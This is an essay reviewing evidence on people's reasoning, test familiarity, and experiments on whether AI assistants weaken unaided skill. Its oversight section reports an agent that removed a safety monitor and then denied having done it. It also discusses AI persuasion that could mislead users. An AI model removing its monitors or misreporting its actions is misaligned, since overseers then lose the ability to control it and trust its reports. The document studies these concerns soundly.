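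Jerrim, Parker and Shure (2023), in *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data*, analysed answers from 40,550 students in nine English-speaking countries. Boys overclaimed more than girls, by 0.2 to 0.3 SD in most countries, and students from better-off families overclaimed more than poorer ones. Americans and Canadians overclaimed most, and Scottish and Irish students least. Students who overclaimed more also tended to be more overconfident in general. Two-thirds of the quarter who overclaimed most were confident they could work out a car's petrol consumption, compared with 40% of those who overclaimed least. Even among students of the same measured ability, background and school, the biggest overclaimers were about 0.4 SD more confident in their mathematics.

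A fake concept has one great advantage over a real question for measuring a trend. There is nothing to know about it, so it can't get easier, which removes the main cause of the hard–easy effect. However, a student who ticks "know it well" for everything without reading would count as a serious overclaimer. Jerrim and colleagues argue that careless answering doesn't explain overclaiming, because overclaiming was unrelated to how much effort students said they had put into the test. But a student who isn't reading the questions won't answer the one about effort carefully either. Comparing each student's claims about fake concepts with her claims about real ones would be safer, as with true and false headlines.

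The 2012 and 2022 rounds of PISA can be compared, at least roughly. The 2022 questionnaire repeated two fake terms from 2012, "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction", with the same five possible answers. It left out "proper number", but this matters little because Jerrim and colleagues suspect that some students misread that term. An analyst could rescore the 2012 answers using only the two repeated terms.

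But the list around the fake concepts shrank from 16 concepts to 12 and gained some very familiar ones, such as the area of a circle and Pythagoras' theorem. "Subjunctive scaling" looks stranger next to those than next to "radicals" and "vectors", so students in 2022 might have claimed to know it less often without being any more honest about their knowledge. Responses to two fake mathematical concepts in two survey years would be weak evidence for a trend. They would still be the closest thing to a measure of how well ordinary people know what they know, taken ten years apart in large representative samples.

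### A test that too many people have seen

The bat-and-ball problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. The test measures whether people stop to check an answer that comes to mind easily. This is close to calibration, since people who wrongly answer 10p usually feel sure of it. The test might seem well suited to tracking people over many years because it is short and researchers have used it in hundreds of studies.

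The test's shortness is also its weakness, because the original has only three questions. In another, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people have to work out when it covered half the lake. The tempting answer is 24 days, but the right one is 47. The questions have since appeared in bestselling books, lectures and many online surveys, so someone who remembers that the answer is 5p can get the mark without reflecting.

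Several studies found that people who said they had seen the questions before scored higher. That doesn't prove that seeing them helped, because careful thinkers may also be more likely to remember a puzzle. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, avoided this problem by using records of who had taken the test. They followed 14,053 online workers, some of whom took it as many as 25 times. Each extra attempt added only 0.024 correct answers on average, and the gains came entirely from the minority who kept spending time on the questions.

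Familiarity also seems to do little harm to the test's validity, meaning how well it predicts other things about people. *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures* (Białek and Pennycook, 2018) combined six studies with about 2,500 participants. People who reported having seen the test scored higher, but this did not significantly weaken the relationship between their scores and another trait, such as numeracy or religious belief, in any of 17 comparisons.

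This is reassuring for psychologists who want to compare people with one another, but much less so for anyone who wants to compare 2005 with 2025. If a popular book raised everyone's score by half a mark, the most reflective people would still score highest and the test would predict just as well as before, but the average would have risen without anyone becoming more reflective. Being told the answers in a book or lecture is also different from taking the test repeatedly. The OECD limits this problem in PISA by keeping the questions it plans to reuse secret, but the bat-and-ball question is already too well known for that.

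## The argument that reliance on AI weakens independent thinking, and the reply that person and tool belong together

The tests described so far measure how well people think on their own. Some people fear that scores will fall as AI assistants do more of our thinking. Others reply that these are the wrong tests, because people will soon have an assistant whenever they need to think, just as they now have a calculator whenever they need to divide.

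The case for worrying comes in several versions, but most of them rely on something like this:

1. People keep their reasoning in good shape by practising it.
2. AI assistants take away much of that practice, including practice at choosing what to ask and judging the answer.
3. People don't make up for the lost practice elsewhere.
4. It still matters how well people reason without help.
5. So widespread reliance on AI assistants does harm.

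If the first four claims are true, relying on assistants has a drawback. But anyone who wants to conclude that people should rely on them less also has to argue that the loss of unaided reasoning outweighs the gain from better and faster answers.

### Whether people get out of practice

Andreas Schleicher, who directs the OECD's work on education, defends the claim about practice in the foreword to the PISA 2025 results. Schleicher writes that nobody gets fit by watching sport, and that learning likewise takes a "productive cognitive struggle of the mind with new material". Schleicher expects an assistant to hold back students' development if it spares them this struggle, but not if it helps them with it.

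Schleicher is writing about students who are learning something for the first time. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission, makes the further claim that adults lose skills they already have, and supports it with examples from older technologies. Pilots who mostly fly on autopilot lose some manual skill and some awareness of what is going on around them. People who have used satellite navigation more over their lives have slightly worse spatial memory. The correlation is about −0.2, so navigation habits account for about 4% of the differences between people. In a follow-up, heavier users' spatial memory declined faster. *Cognitive Debt* treats this as proof that navigation devices caused the decline, but people chose how much to use them, so those whose memory was already getting worse may have used them more.

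Reasoning may also be harder to lose than a sense of direction. A driver who follows a device everywhere gets almost no practice at finding the way. Someone who asks an assistant to write her reports still practises reasoning when she decides whether to change jobs or works out why the boiler has stopped. She might get worse at spotting a gap in a report while her general ability stays the same. The Norwegian conscripts' scores showed a similar pattern, falling in arithmetic but holding steady on the shape puzzles.

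How much practice people lose depends on what the tool takes over. With only a calculator, the reader of the mushroom story has to know which two numbers to divide. With a search engine, she has to choose the search terms and decide which results to believe. If she asks an AI assistant whether to eat more mushrooms, it can pick the studies, weigh them and give her a recommendation, so she only practises reading the answer.

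In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) use the term "belief offloading" for when people hand over to AI the work of forming and upholding their beliefs, which then affects how they act and what else they believe. Evan Risko, a professor who studies cognitive offloading, told Time (2026) that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours". *The synthetic position* draws a similar contrast between search engines, which changed what people bothered to remember because they could always look up the facts, and chatbots, which take part in the conversation.

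In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) consider the risks to whole societies. They argue that offloading thinking to AI differs in kind from offloading it to earlier technologies, and risks cognitive decline. They also warn about AI's power to persuade, and about feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems draw on. They expect these dangers to make one another worse. For instance, people who have stopped checking claims are easier to persuade, and the false claims they repeat online may become training data for future models. Yang and colleagues also think AI could greatly improve how people form beliefs, but not by default.

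*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that people come to judge answers by how plausible they sound rather than by the evidence. It attributes this to AI systems having no internal way to form or revise beliefs. That claim is doubtful, since assistants can now look up sources and run calculations to check an answer. The argument also doesn't need such a strong claim, because people could get out of practice just as easily by relying on a system with excellent judgement.

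People can also use an assistant without handing over their judgement. A student who writes an essay and then asks for the strongest objections to it may do more judging than she would have alone. The World Economic Forum's *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience* (2026) accepts that AI "does not inherently diminish human reasoning", though it raises concerns about what happens when AI becomes the main interpreter of information. Whether assistants reduce practice overall therefore depends on how most people use them, which can't be inferred from what the technology can do.

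The claim that people don't make up for lost practice has the least support. Even some who expect reasoning to decay admit that they don't know what people do with the effort they save. They are pessimistic mainly because someone who has checked fifty answers and found them all correct has little reason to check the next one, and may lose the habit without deciding to. *Cognitive Debt* adds that beginners may never develop professional judgement if AI does the routine work they used to do.

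The effect of relying on AI probably varies a lot from person to person. *Time* raises the possibility that experts, and people who enjoy thinking, can use an assistant as a "thought partner" and stay thoughtful. If so, the harm would fall mostly on people who find thinking tedious.

### Catching the assistant's mistakes

Suppose people do get worse at reasoning alone. If their assistants are nearly always right, it isn't obvious why this matters.

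The most common answer is that someone has to catch the remaining mistakes. People sometimes express this as a formula in which safety equals accuracy times vigilance, so a more accurate assistant may make no one safer if its users check it less. Here is a hypothetical user with two assistants:

| | Older assistant | Newer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 99% |
| Vigilance (share of errors she catches) | 60% | 30% |
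| Accuracy × vigilance | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Errors she misses per 1,000 answers | 40 | 7 |

She misses far fewer errors with the newer assistant, even though the formula implies that she is much less safe with it. The rate at which errors get past her is the assistant's error rate times the share of errors she fails to notice, or (1 − accuracy) × (1 − vigilance). Even if she stopped checking the newer assistant altogether, she would miss only 10 errors in 1,000 answers. The formula correctly gives higher accuracy and lower vigilance opposite effects on safety, but it gives vigilance too much weight when errors are rare.

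She could still be worse off. The errors that remain in a very accurate assistant are likely to be in unusual cases, where she would also find them hard to notice. If each one did six times as much harm as a typical error by the older assistant, the total harm would be slightly greater than before. She may also build on a wrong answer, so that one mistake in the morning affects everything she asks that afternoon.

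Checking can do harm too. If she caught 3 of the newer assistant's 10 errors but also rejected 2% of its 990 correct answers, she would throw away about 20 right answers. As with true and false headlines, she needs to tell good answers from bad ones, and being suspicious of everything doesn't help.

This is a better argument for unaided reasoning than the formula itself. Vigilance against errors takes skill as well as attention. People could start paying attention again tomorrow if they had a reason to, but if ten years of relying on assistants have left someone unable to recognise a bad statistical argument, she won't find the flaw however carefully she reads.

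### Oversight, manipulation and many independent views

Besides mistakes, people need to watch for AI systems that misreport their own actions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied having done it. Someone had to be able to establish what had happened without relying on the agent's account. *Cognitive Debt* argues that people can't oversee advanced AI unless they keep thinking for themselves.

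Overseeing AI systems may require some people to reason well without AI, but it doesn't follow that everyone has to. Few people oversee AI systems for a living, and a society could train them specially, as airlines make pilots practise for emergencies. Once AI systems are more capable than their overseers, the overseers will also need help from other AI systems. The general public matters more for political oversight, because voters choose the governments that regulate AI, and the World Economic Forum points out that democracies rely on citizens who can tell evidence from persuasion.

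Another reason to want people to reason well alone is to help them resist manipulation. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes, and that it may not be reliably truthful. Someone who gets all her information from one assistant can't use it to find out whether it is misleading her. Asking another company's assistant would help unless both misled her in the same way. But if AI becomes that persuasive, even excellent reasoners might not be able to resist it. Unaided reasoning seems most useful against an AI that is only about as persuasive as a good salesman.

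The last reason concerns groups. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of "monocultures", in which everyone gathers information, frames problems and weighs evidence in the same way. This can worsen a group's decisions even if it improves each member's judgement.

Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because the individual errors mostly cancel out. Now suppose they all ask the same assistant, which is right 90% of the time, and vote as it suggests. Each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%, because everyone now makes the same errors.

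Real voters are never this independent. They read the same newspapers and listen to the same friends, so their errors overlap. If they overlapped completely, the majority would be right only 60% of the time, and the assistant would do much better. An assistant that was right 99% of the time would beat the majority whether voters' errors were independent or overlapped completely. The danger is greatest where people's errors vary and the assistant is good but not excellent. Many political and moral questions may be like this, and it is also hard to find out how good the assistant is on them.

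### The reply that minds include their tools

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that thinking can happen partly outside the head. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells their example, in which Inga and Otto want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has a memory impairment, so he looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

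They defend this with the parity principle, which *Extended active inference* quotes. Under this principle, something in the outside world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened in that person's head. On this view, excluding the notebook because it is made of paper would be prejudice in favour of brains.

On this view, testing Otto without his notebook is a little like testing Inga with part of her brain switched off. He would do badly, but his result would be a poor measure of how well he gets around New York. Driving examiners let people wear their glasses for the eyesight test for much the same reason.

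A fall in unaided scores is not necessarily a loss. Suppose a woman scored 60 on some task before she had an assistant, and now scores 85 with it and 55 without it. If she has it 95% of the time, her average is 0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 55, or 83.5. She would be worse off than before only if she had to work without it more than five-sixths of the time.

In 2025 Clark applied the idea to generative AI. According to *Cognitive Debt*, which partly disagrees with him, Clark argues that humans have always been "hybrid thinking systems", so those who fear that AI makes people dumber misunderstand what thinking is.

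Writing is the best precedent for the view that person and tool belong together. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* points out that people have long used writing, diagrams and notebooks to remember, compare and decide. Without them, nobody could check a long proof or compare what two historians had said about the same battle. Writing is now so much a part of thinking that hardly anyone counts it as help. Socrates distrusted it, but many people now worry about the fall in PISA reading scores, which measure how well teenagers use it.

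Calculators are a closer match for AI assistants because they do some of the work themselves. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* lists them among the technologies that people feared would harm the mind by letting people skip the effort that builds a skill. That fear may have been partly justified if calculators are part of the reason young Norwegian men got worse at arithmetic. But an accountant with a spreadsheet can answer questions that no one in 1957 would have had time to work out by hand.

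Clark's side can also argue that people put the effort a tool saves them into something harder. *Cognitive Debt* describes research from 2011 in which people remembered less of what they expected to be able to look up, but remembered better where to find it. Clark's own example is the board game Go, where human players became more inventive after AI programs revealed new strategies. They explored long-neglected kinds of play rather than just copying the programs' moves.

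The Go example is encouraging, but it also fits the critics' view, because it shows that AI can be an excellent teacher for people who still have to perform unaided. Professionals study with AI programs but must play their matches without them, so they have a strong reason to keep practising and soon find out whether their own ideas work. An office worker who will never have to write a report alone has neither the reason nor the feedback.

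### How the two sides answer each other

The critics' best reply is that an assistant can take over the user's judgement. A calculator does one narrow job almost perfectly, and its user still has to decide what to calculate and what to do with the result. If she multiplies where she should have divided, the answer will often look absurd. But a user who relies on an assistant for judgement may have stopped using the ability she needs to notice a bad answer.

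Otto's notebook also differs from a chatbot by Clark and Chalmers's own criteria. They count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, can easily look things up in it, automatically trusts what it contains, and accepted the information before he wrote it down, though they are less sure that the last condition is necessary. An assistant's answer to a new question fails that last condition, because the user has never considered it before. The condition about automatic trust is a bigger problem for the reply. The more readily a user accepts what an assistant tells her, the better it qualifies as part of her mind, but this ready acceptance is exactly what the critics fear.

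Clark seems to see the danger. According to *Cognitive Debt*, he recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", which means critically evaluating what we incorporate into our minds. But the tool being evaluated can't do all of the evaluating. Some critics go further and speak of an "extracted mind", in which AI copies people's skills and then replaces them.

Those on Clark's side have a good answer to the claim about judgement, since people have always handed some of it over. A patient who takes the tablets her doctor prescribes usually hasn't weighed the trials herself. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, compares depending on AI to depending on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. It treats such dependence as healthy in many cases, provided that people's trust responds to how reliable the source is.

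If that is right, people need only know when to trust an assistant, which takes source evaluation and calibration, rather than be able to produce every answer alone. That is much less to ask of them, but they may not manage it. Most of the American students in the Stanford study couldn't tell which websites deserved their trust, and a fluent assistant gives them fewer clues than a website does.

Patients can also trust doctors partly because other people check them. Medical schools set exams, regulators investigate complaints, and other doctors notice bad prescriptions. Most users could safely stop checking their assistants if enough others kept checking well. But checking takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to other people, so too few may bother unless someone pays them to. This suggests that improving how experts test AI systems may be a better remedy than asking everyone to think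 harder.

Clark's view answers the simplest worry, that a fall in unaided scores is a loss in itself. For many tasks, such a fall may matter no more than forgetting how to do long division. The view is much less convincing about the skills people need for judging the assistant, because having the assistant available doesn't make up for losing those skills.

### What developers say they want

Developers have begun to take a position on this. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised it around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating agency as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves".

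A passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* gives the example of a user who wants to send an angry email and might regret it later. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz summarizes this as saying that the model should warn people when they are being idiots, then let them go ahead.

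This protects people's freedom to decide, but they could keep that freedom while losing the skill to decide well. Respecting the freedom can even conflict with building the skill. If a student asks for a finished essay, a model faithful to her intentions would write it, while a model designed to strengthen her abilities might offer to help with an outline. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI added its guidance on agency as defaults, and Constantin reports that users and developers can change most of the defaults. A student who is determined to avoid the work can therefore probably get her essay. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give little guidance on hard cases like this one. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

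Anthropic's document addresses reliance more directly. It lists "problematic forms of complacency and dependence" among the ways AI can damage how people form beliefs, and says that Anthropic wants its models to help people be "smarter and saner", though this may sometimes have to be balanced against more straightforward kinds of helpfulness. Both companies earn money when people use their assistants, so neither is entirely disinterested about how much reliance is healthy. Their policies state aims, and studies of users would be needed to show whether the assistants achieve them.

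### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Part of the dispute is about values. Some people would rather think for themselves even if an assistant would do it better, just as some would rather cook than order in, and no experiment will show that they are wrong. But much of the dispute is about facts that researchers could establish.

The most basic question is whether using an assistant for a task makes people worse at doing it without one, and for how long. Randomised trials have begun to test this. Whether the loss is permanent matters because, if a week of practice restores the skill, people could safely let it lapse until they needed it.

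Researchers know less about where the saved effort goes. To find out, they could give assistants to a random half of a company's analysts, record how everyone spends their time for a year, and test them all on difficult problems without help. The results would strongly support Clark's side if the analysts with assistants took on harder work and did at least as well on the test as the others, and would strongly support the critics if they wrote more reports of the same kind and did worse.

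It is also unclear how much practice at reasoning without an assistant helps people catch an assistant's errors. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning trainees to learn a subject with or without an assistant, then asking them to review an assistant's answers that contain planted mistakes. If those who learned without one caught many more of the mistakes, unaided skill would matter even for people who always have an assistant. If there was no difference, the best reason for worrying about unaided scores would be much weaker. The result would also depend on whether people judge the answers or adopt them without judging them, which some researchers call cognitive surrender.

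Finally, researchers could measure whether assistants make people's errors more alike. They could ask several thousand people the same factual questions, let a random half use their usual assistants, and count how often people in each half give the same wrong answer. They should also compare how often the majority answer in each half is right, since individuals could become more accurate while the majority answer became less so.

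## What happens to unaided performance after people use AI

To find out whether AI assistants make people worse at working alone, researchers let some people use one and then test everyone without help. Several of these experiments found that people did worse after using AI, while others found no difference or an improvement. A lower score can also have several explanations, and not all of them involve AI weakening people's minds.

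### Four ways to get a lower score

Suppose a woman practises fractions with an AI assistant for 15 minutes, while a man practises without one. Both then take a test without AI, and she scores lower.

She may have *learned less* than he did, since he improved with practice while she is only as good at fractions as she was that morning. If she could do the problems before she used the assistant and now can't, she may have *lost a skill*, which researchers call deskilling. She may have become *less persistent*, so that she gives up on problems she could still solve. Or she may be experiencing a *contrast effect*, in which fractions feel slow for a short time because an assistant has just done them instantly, though her ability hasn't changed.

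Each of these explanations needs different evidence. To show that she learned less, researchers only have to compare her with similar people who practised alone. To show that she lost a skill, they also need her earlier scores on equally hard problems. They can detect a loss of persistence only if they record giving up separately from wrong answers. To rule out a contrast effect, they have to test her again later, when the effect should have worn off.

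### Fractions with and without GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants did 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and then three more. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, although participants had been told it would be missing for some problems. Everyone did the last three problems without AI and could skip any of them.

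A larger experiment repeated this with 11 practice problems and added a short test at the start. The last experiment used reading instead of fractions. People read pairs of short texts that disagreed and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. They answered five of these questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved after working alone | Skipped after using AI | Skipped after working alone |
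|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Larger fractions experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading experiment | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the assistant solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, though in the larger fractions experiment that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24).

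The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too big. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the assistant. If none of the excluded people could have solved any of the final problems, which is an extreme assumption, the gap would disappear, with averages of 54% for those who worked alone and 55% for those with AI. Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and used the opening test to decide whom to exclude in the larger experiment. The 6-point gap they found there, or 0.20 SD, is a better guide to the size of the effect.

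Part of this gap comes from people giving up, because a skipped problem counted as wrong. But people who had used the assistant also made more mistakes. In the larger experiment, they solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% for people who had worked alone.

The simplest explanation is that they had practised less. The first problem in the final test, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared in the practice set, and the second contained the same sum, 2/3 + 1/4. Someone who had worked out the practice problem a few minutes earlier had an advantage over someone who had copied its answer, 11/20, from the sidebar.

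There is little sign that anyone lost a skill, and it would be very surprising if a few minutes with a chatbot made adults forget how to add fractions. People who mostly asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final test than on the opening one, while people who worked alone scored about the same on both. But the final test was harder, since two of its three problems took more than one step and every opening problem took only one. People who worked alone apparently improved enough with practice to keep up with the harder problems, and people who mostly asked for answers did not.

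### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In the larger fractions experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had mainly asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like people who had never had the assistant.

Because people chose how to use the assistant, this suggests but doesn't prove that hints are harmless and answers are not. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used it at all. They had practised in nearly the same way as people without access, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people without access. The assistant can't have caused that difference, since they ignored it. They were probably keener or better at fractions, even though the opening test showed no significant difference between the groups. If people who ignore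 an assistant do better than average, people who ask it for hints might also do better than people who ask for answers, whatever effect the assistant has.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up more. When an assistant finishes a task in seconds, people may come to expect the task to take seconds, so doing it alone feels like more work. This would make them more likely to use the assistant next time, which would shift their expectations further. People who never struggle through a problem alone may also not learn that they can, and so give up on problems they could solve. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not measure what people expected or how capable they felt.

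The idea about expectations also describes a contrast effect well. The final problems came straight after the assistant disappeared, so the experiments can't show whether people would still have given up more the next day. In the later experiments, Liu and colleagues gave people without AI a sidebar of worked examples or tips and removed it before the final problems. This addresses the worry that a sudden change on the screen put people off, but losing a page of tips is very different from losing an assistant that does the work for you.

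Participants also had little reason to persist, because Liu and colleagues told them they would be paid the same however many problems they solved. Someone who skips a fraction problem in a $2.60 online study might not give up on a task with real consequences, such as a tax return.

### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI while learning helped students do better afterward without it. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, a US liberal arts college, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, while the rest had only the web and the library. All the students then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, they took a ten-question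 test and wrote another essay, again without help.

Students with access to AI got about 63% of the questions right on the first test, compared with 56% for those without. A week later they got about 55% right, compared with 50%. Both gaps are 0.27 SD. The margins of error are wide, from almost nothing to about half an SD, so the experiment is much better evidence that students gained than of how much.

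These figures come from the version published in July 2026. The results have barely changed since the March version, in which Contractor and Reyes put the gain at 0.25 SD in the first test and 0.27 SD a week later. However, they reported in March that about 110% of the gain lasted and in July that 76% did, because they switched from comparing the two gaps in SDs to comparing them in percentage points. The gap fell from 6.7 to 5.1 points, but scores were less spread out on the later, longer test, so the smaller gap was worth as many SDs. The finding about essays also changed. In the March version, graders rated the essays that students wrote with AI more highly. In the July version, that difference was small enough to be chance, but the essays that the same students wrote alone a week later were better in style and relevance.

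Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students with access to AI broke the rules more often during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that the cheating could account for about a third of their lead. It less convincingly explains why they were still ahead on new questions a week later.

The experiments with fractions and with students probably had different results because they tested different things. GPT-5 did exactly what the fractions test measured. Someone who copies 11/20 into a box learns nothing about fractions, but a student who gets ChatGPT to draft an essay on gene editing can still learn something by reading it. The Middlebury students also had more reason to learn, because they knew they would take a test and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a draw for $100 prizes.

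They also used AI differently. Among the students who used the ChatGPT account they were given, about half used it mainly to understand the subject, and about a third had it do the work for them. A week later, the students who had used it to understand were 0.29 SD ahead of those without access, and those who had it do the work were 0.19 SD ahead. The groups were too small for the difference between 0.29 and 0.19 to mean much. Even the students who had ChatGPT do the work showed no sign of having learned less than those without AI. But their advantage in essay writing fell from 0.54 SD with ChatGPT to almost nothing without it.

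The experiment's conditions favored AI more than ordinary life does in one important way. Students had little else to do with the 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of them. Those with AI spent less of the time writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, a student who gets a draft in ten seconds can stop working. Contractor and Reyes make this point, and don't conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

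The week's delay makes a contrast effect an unlikely explanation for these results. But the tests measured what students knew about one subject, so the results don't show that the students got better at reasoning in general.

### A chatbot that answers and a tutor that gives hints

Liu and colleagues could only observe who asked for hints, whereas Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the kind of help students received. In their trial, about a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, or without AI. All of them then took an exam alone.

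*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the group without AI during practice, but 17% worse in the exam. If students without AI averaged 60 marks, for example, those who had used the chatbot would average about 50. Students with the hint tutor did 127% better during practice and about as well as students without AI in the exam.

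This is stronger evidence that the kind of help matters, because keener students could not choose the hints. It also shows that practice scores can be a poor measure of learning, since students with the hint tutor more than doubled theirs but gained nothing detectable in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools were a great success. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that students who had used the plain chatbot didn't realise it had left them worse off in the exam.

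The exam results show that students with the plain chatbot learned less than they would have by practising alone, but not that they got worse at mathematics they already knew.

Adults can also learn less from work they hand over to AI. In an experiment Fan describes, professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and didn't finish the work significantly faster. But people can improve a great deal when AI evaluates their work instead of doing it. In a trial with 968 people, participants practised responding to others with empathy while an AI system evaluated and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

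Contractor and Reyes combined 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 SD on tests taken without AI. This average is hard to interpret because it mixes plain chatbots, which can simply give users the answers, with systems that researchers built to teach.

### Whether people can learn to ask for less

Most people use general assistants that give the answer when asked. Maier and colleagues tested whether people would ask for answers less often if they were shown what they were doing. In August 2026, they had 704 people in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then do six alone. One group had no AI. The others had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if someone explicitly asked.

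Some of the people with the assistant got feedback after each practice problem. The feedback described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what they might watch for in their own understanding, but it did not tell them to ask for less help. Some people also earned 10 points for a correct answer they had worked out themselves or with general guidance, but only 1 point if they had asked for the full answer.

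The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the full answer to a problem. In the final test, people who had received feedback solved about 66% of the problems, compared with 60% for people who had used the assistant without it. The evidence that feedback improved test scores is not strong, because the estimated 51% increase in the odds of a correct answer had a margin of error running from a 2% fall to a 133% rise. The points scheme made people use the assistant less, but it did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve scores, possibly because the points were not worth any money.

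People who used AI with feedback did only about as well as those who had no AI, who solved 65%. The feedback may have kept the assistant from hurting their performance, but there is no sign that the assistant helped.

People who had the assistant without feedback or the points scheme solved 62%, which was not significantly lower than the 65% for people without AI. Maier and colleagues suggest that their assistant did less harm than GPT-5 in Liu and colleagues' experiments because people had to make an extra effort to get a full answer, and fewer than 40% ever did. Maier and colleagues had also told participants that the final test would be without AI, which may have given participants more reason to practise.

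But the two results are compatible. With about 140 people in each group, Maier and colleagues' 3-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, so the 6-point gap in Liu and colleagues' larger experiment falls well within that range. Maier and colleagues may have made the assistant safer, or they may have tested too few people to detect the same small effect.

### Logic puzzles at a price

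Charging for help is another way to make people ask for less of it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 American graduates puzzles that required putting six objects in order by following five rules. The graduates solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed where one object belonged. For some people, a request deducted a tenth of the points for a solved puzzle, and for others almost a fifth. A solved puzzle earned 15 cents, so each request cost less than 3 cents.

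All three groups got faster at placing objects correctly, so the results show no sign that people lost a skill. People without AI improved by 1.95 objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if help interfered with learning, but the difference between no help and cheap help is weak evidence, with a *p*-value just under 0.10 even on a one-sided test. In the final puzzles, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received none.

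Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time reasoning before they asked for help improved slightly more. How often they asked made no difference once their initial ability was taken into account. This fits the idea that improvement depends on whether people do the thinking themselves, and it would reassure people who use an assistant often but always try the problem first. As with hints, though, people chose how long to think before asking, and those who thought for longer may have enjoyed puzzles more.

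### Doctors who already had the skill

The experiments described so far involved people who were briefly learning or practising something. To test whether using AI can make people lose an established skill, researchers need to study people who already have one. The most quoted study of this kind is about colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI in this study is software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, not a chatbot.

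Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had the software, they used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

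If the software caused this fall, it matters, because doctors who find fewer adenomas prevent fewer cancers. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so something else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients among the possible explanations.

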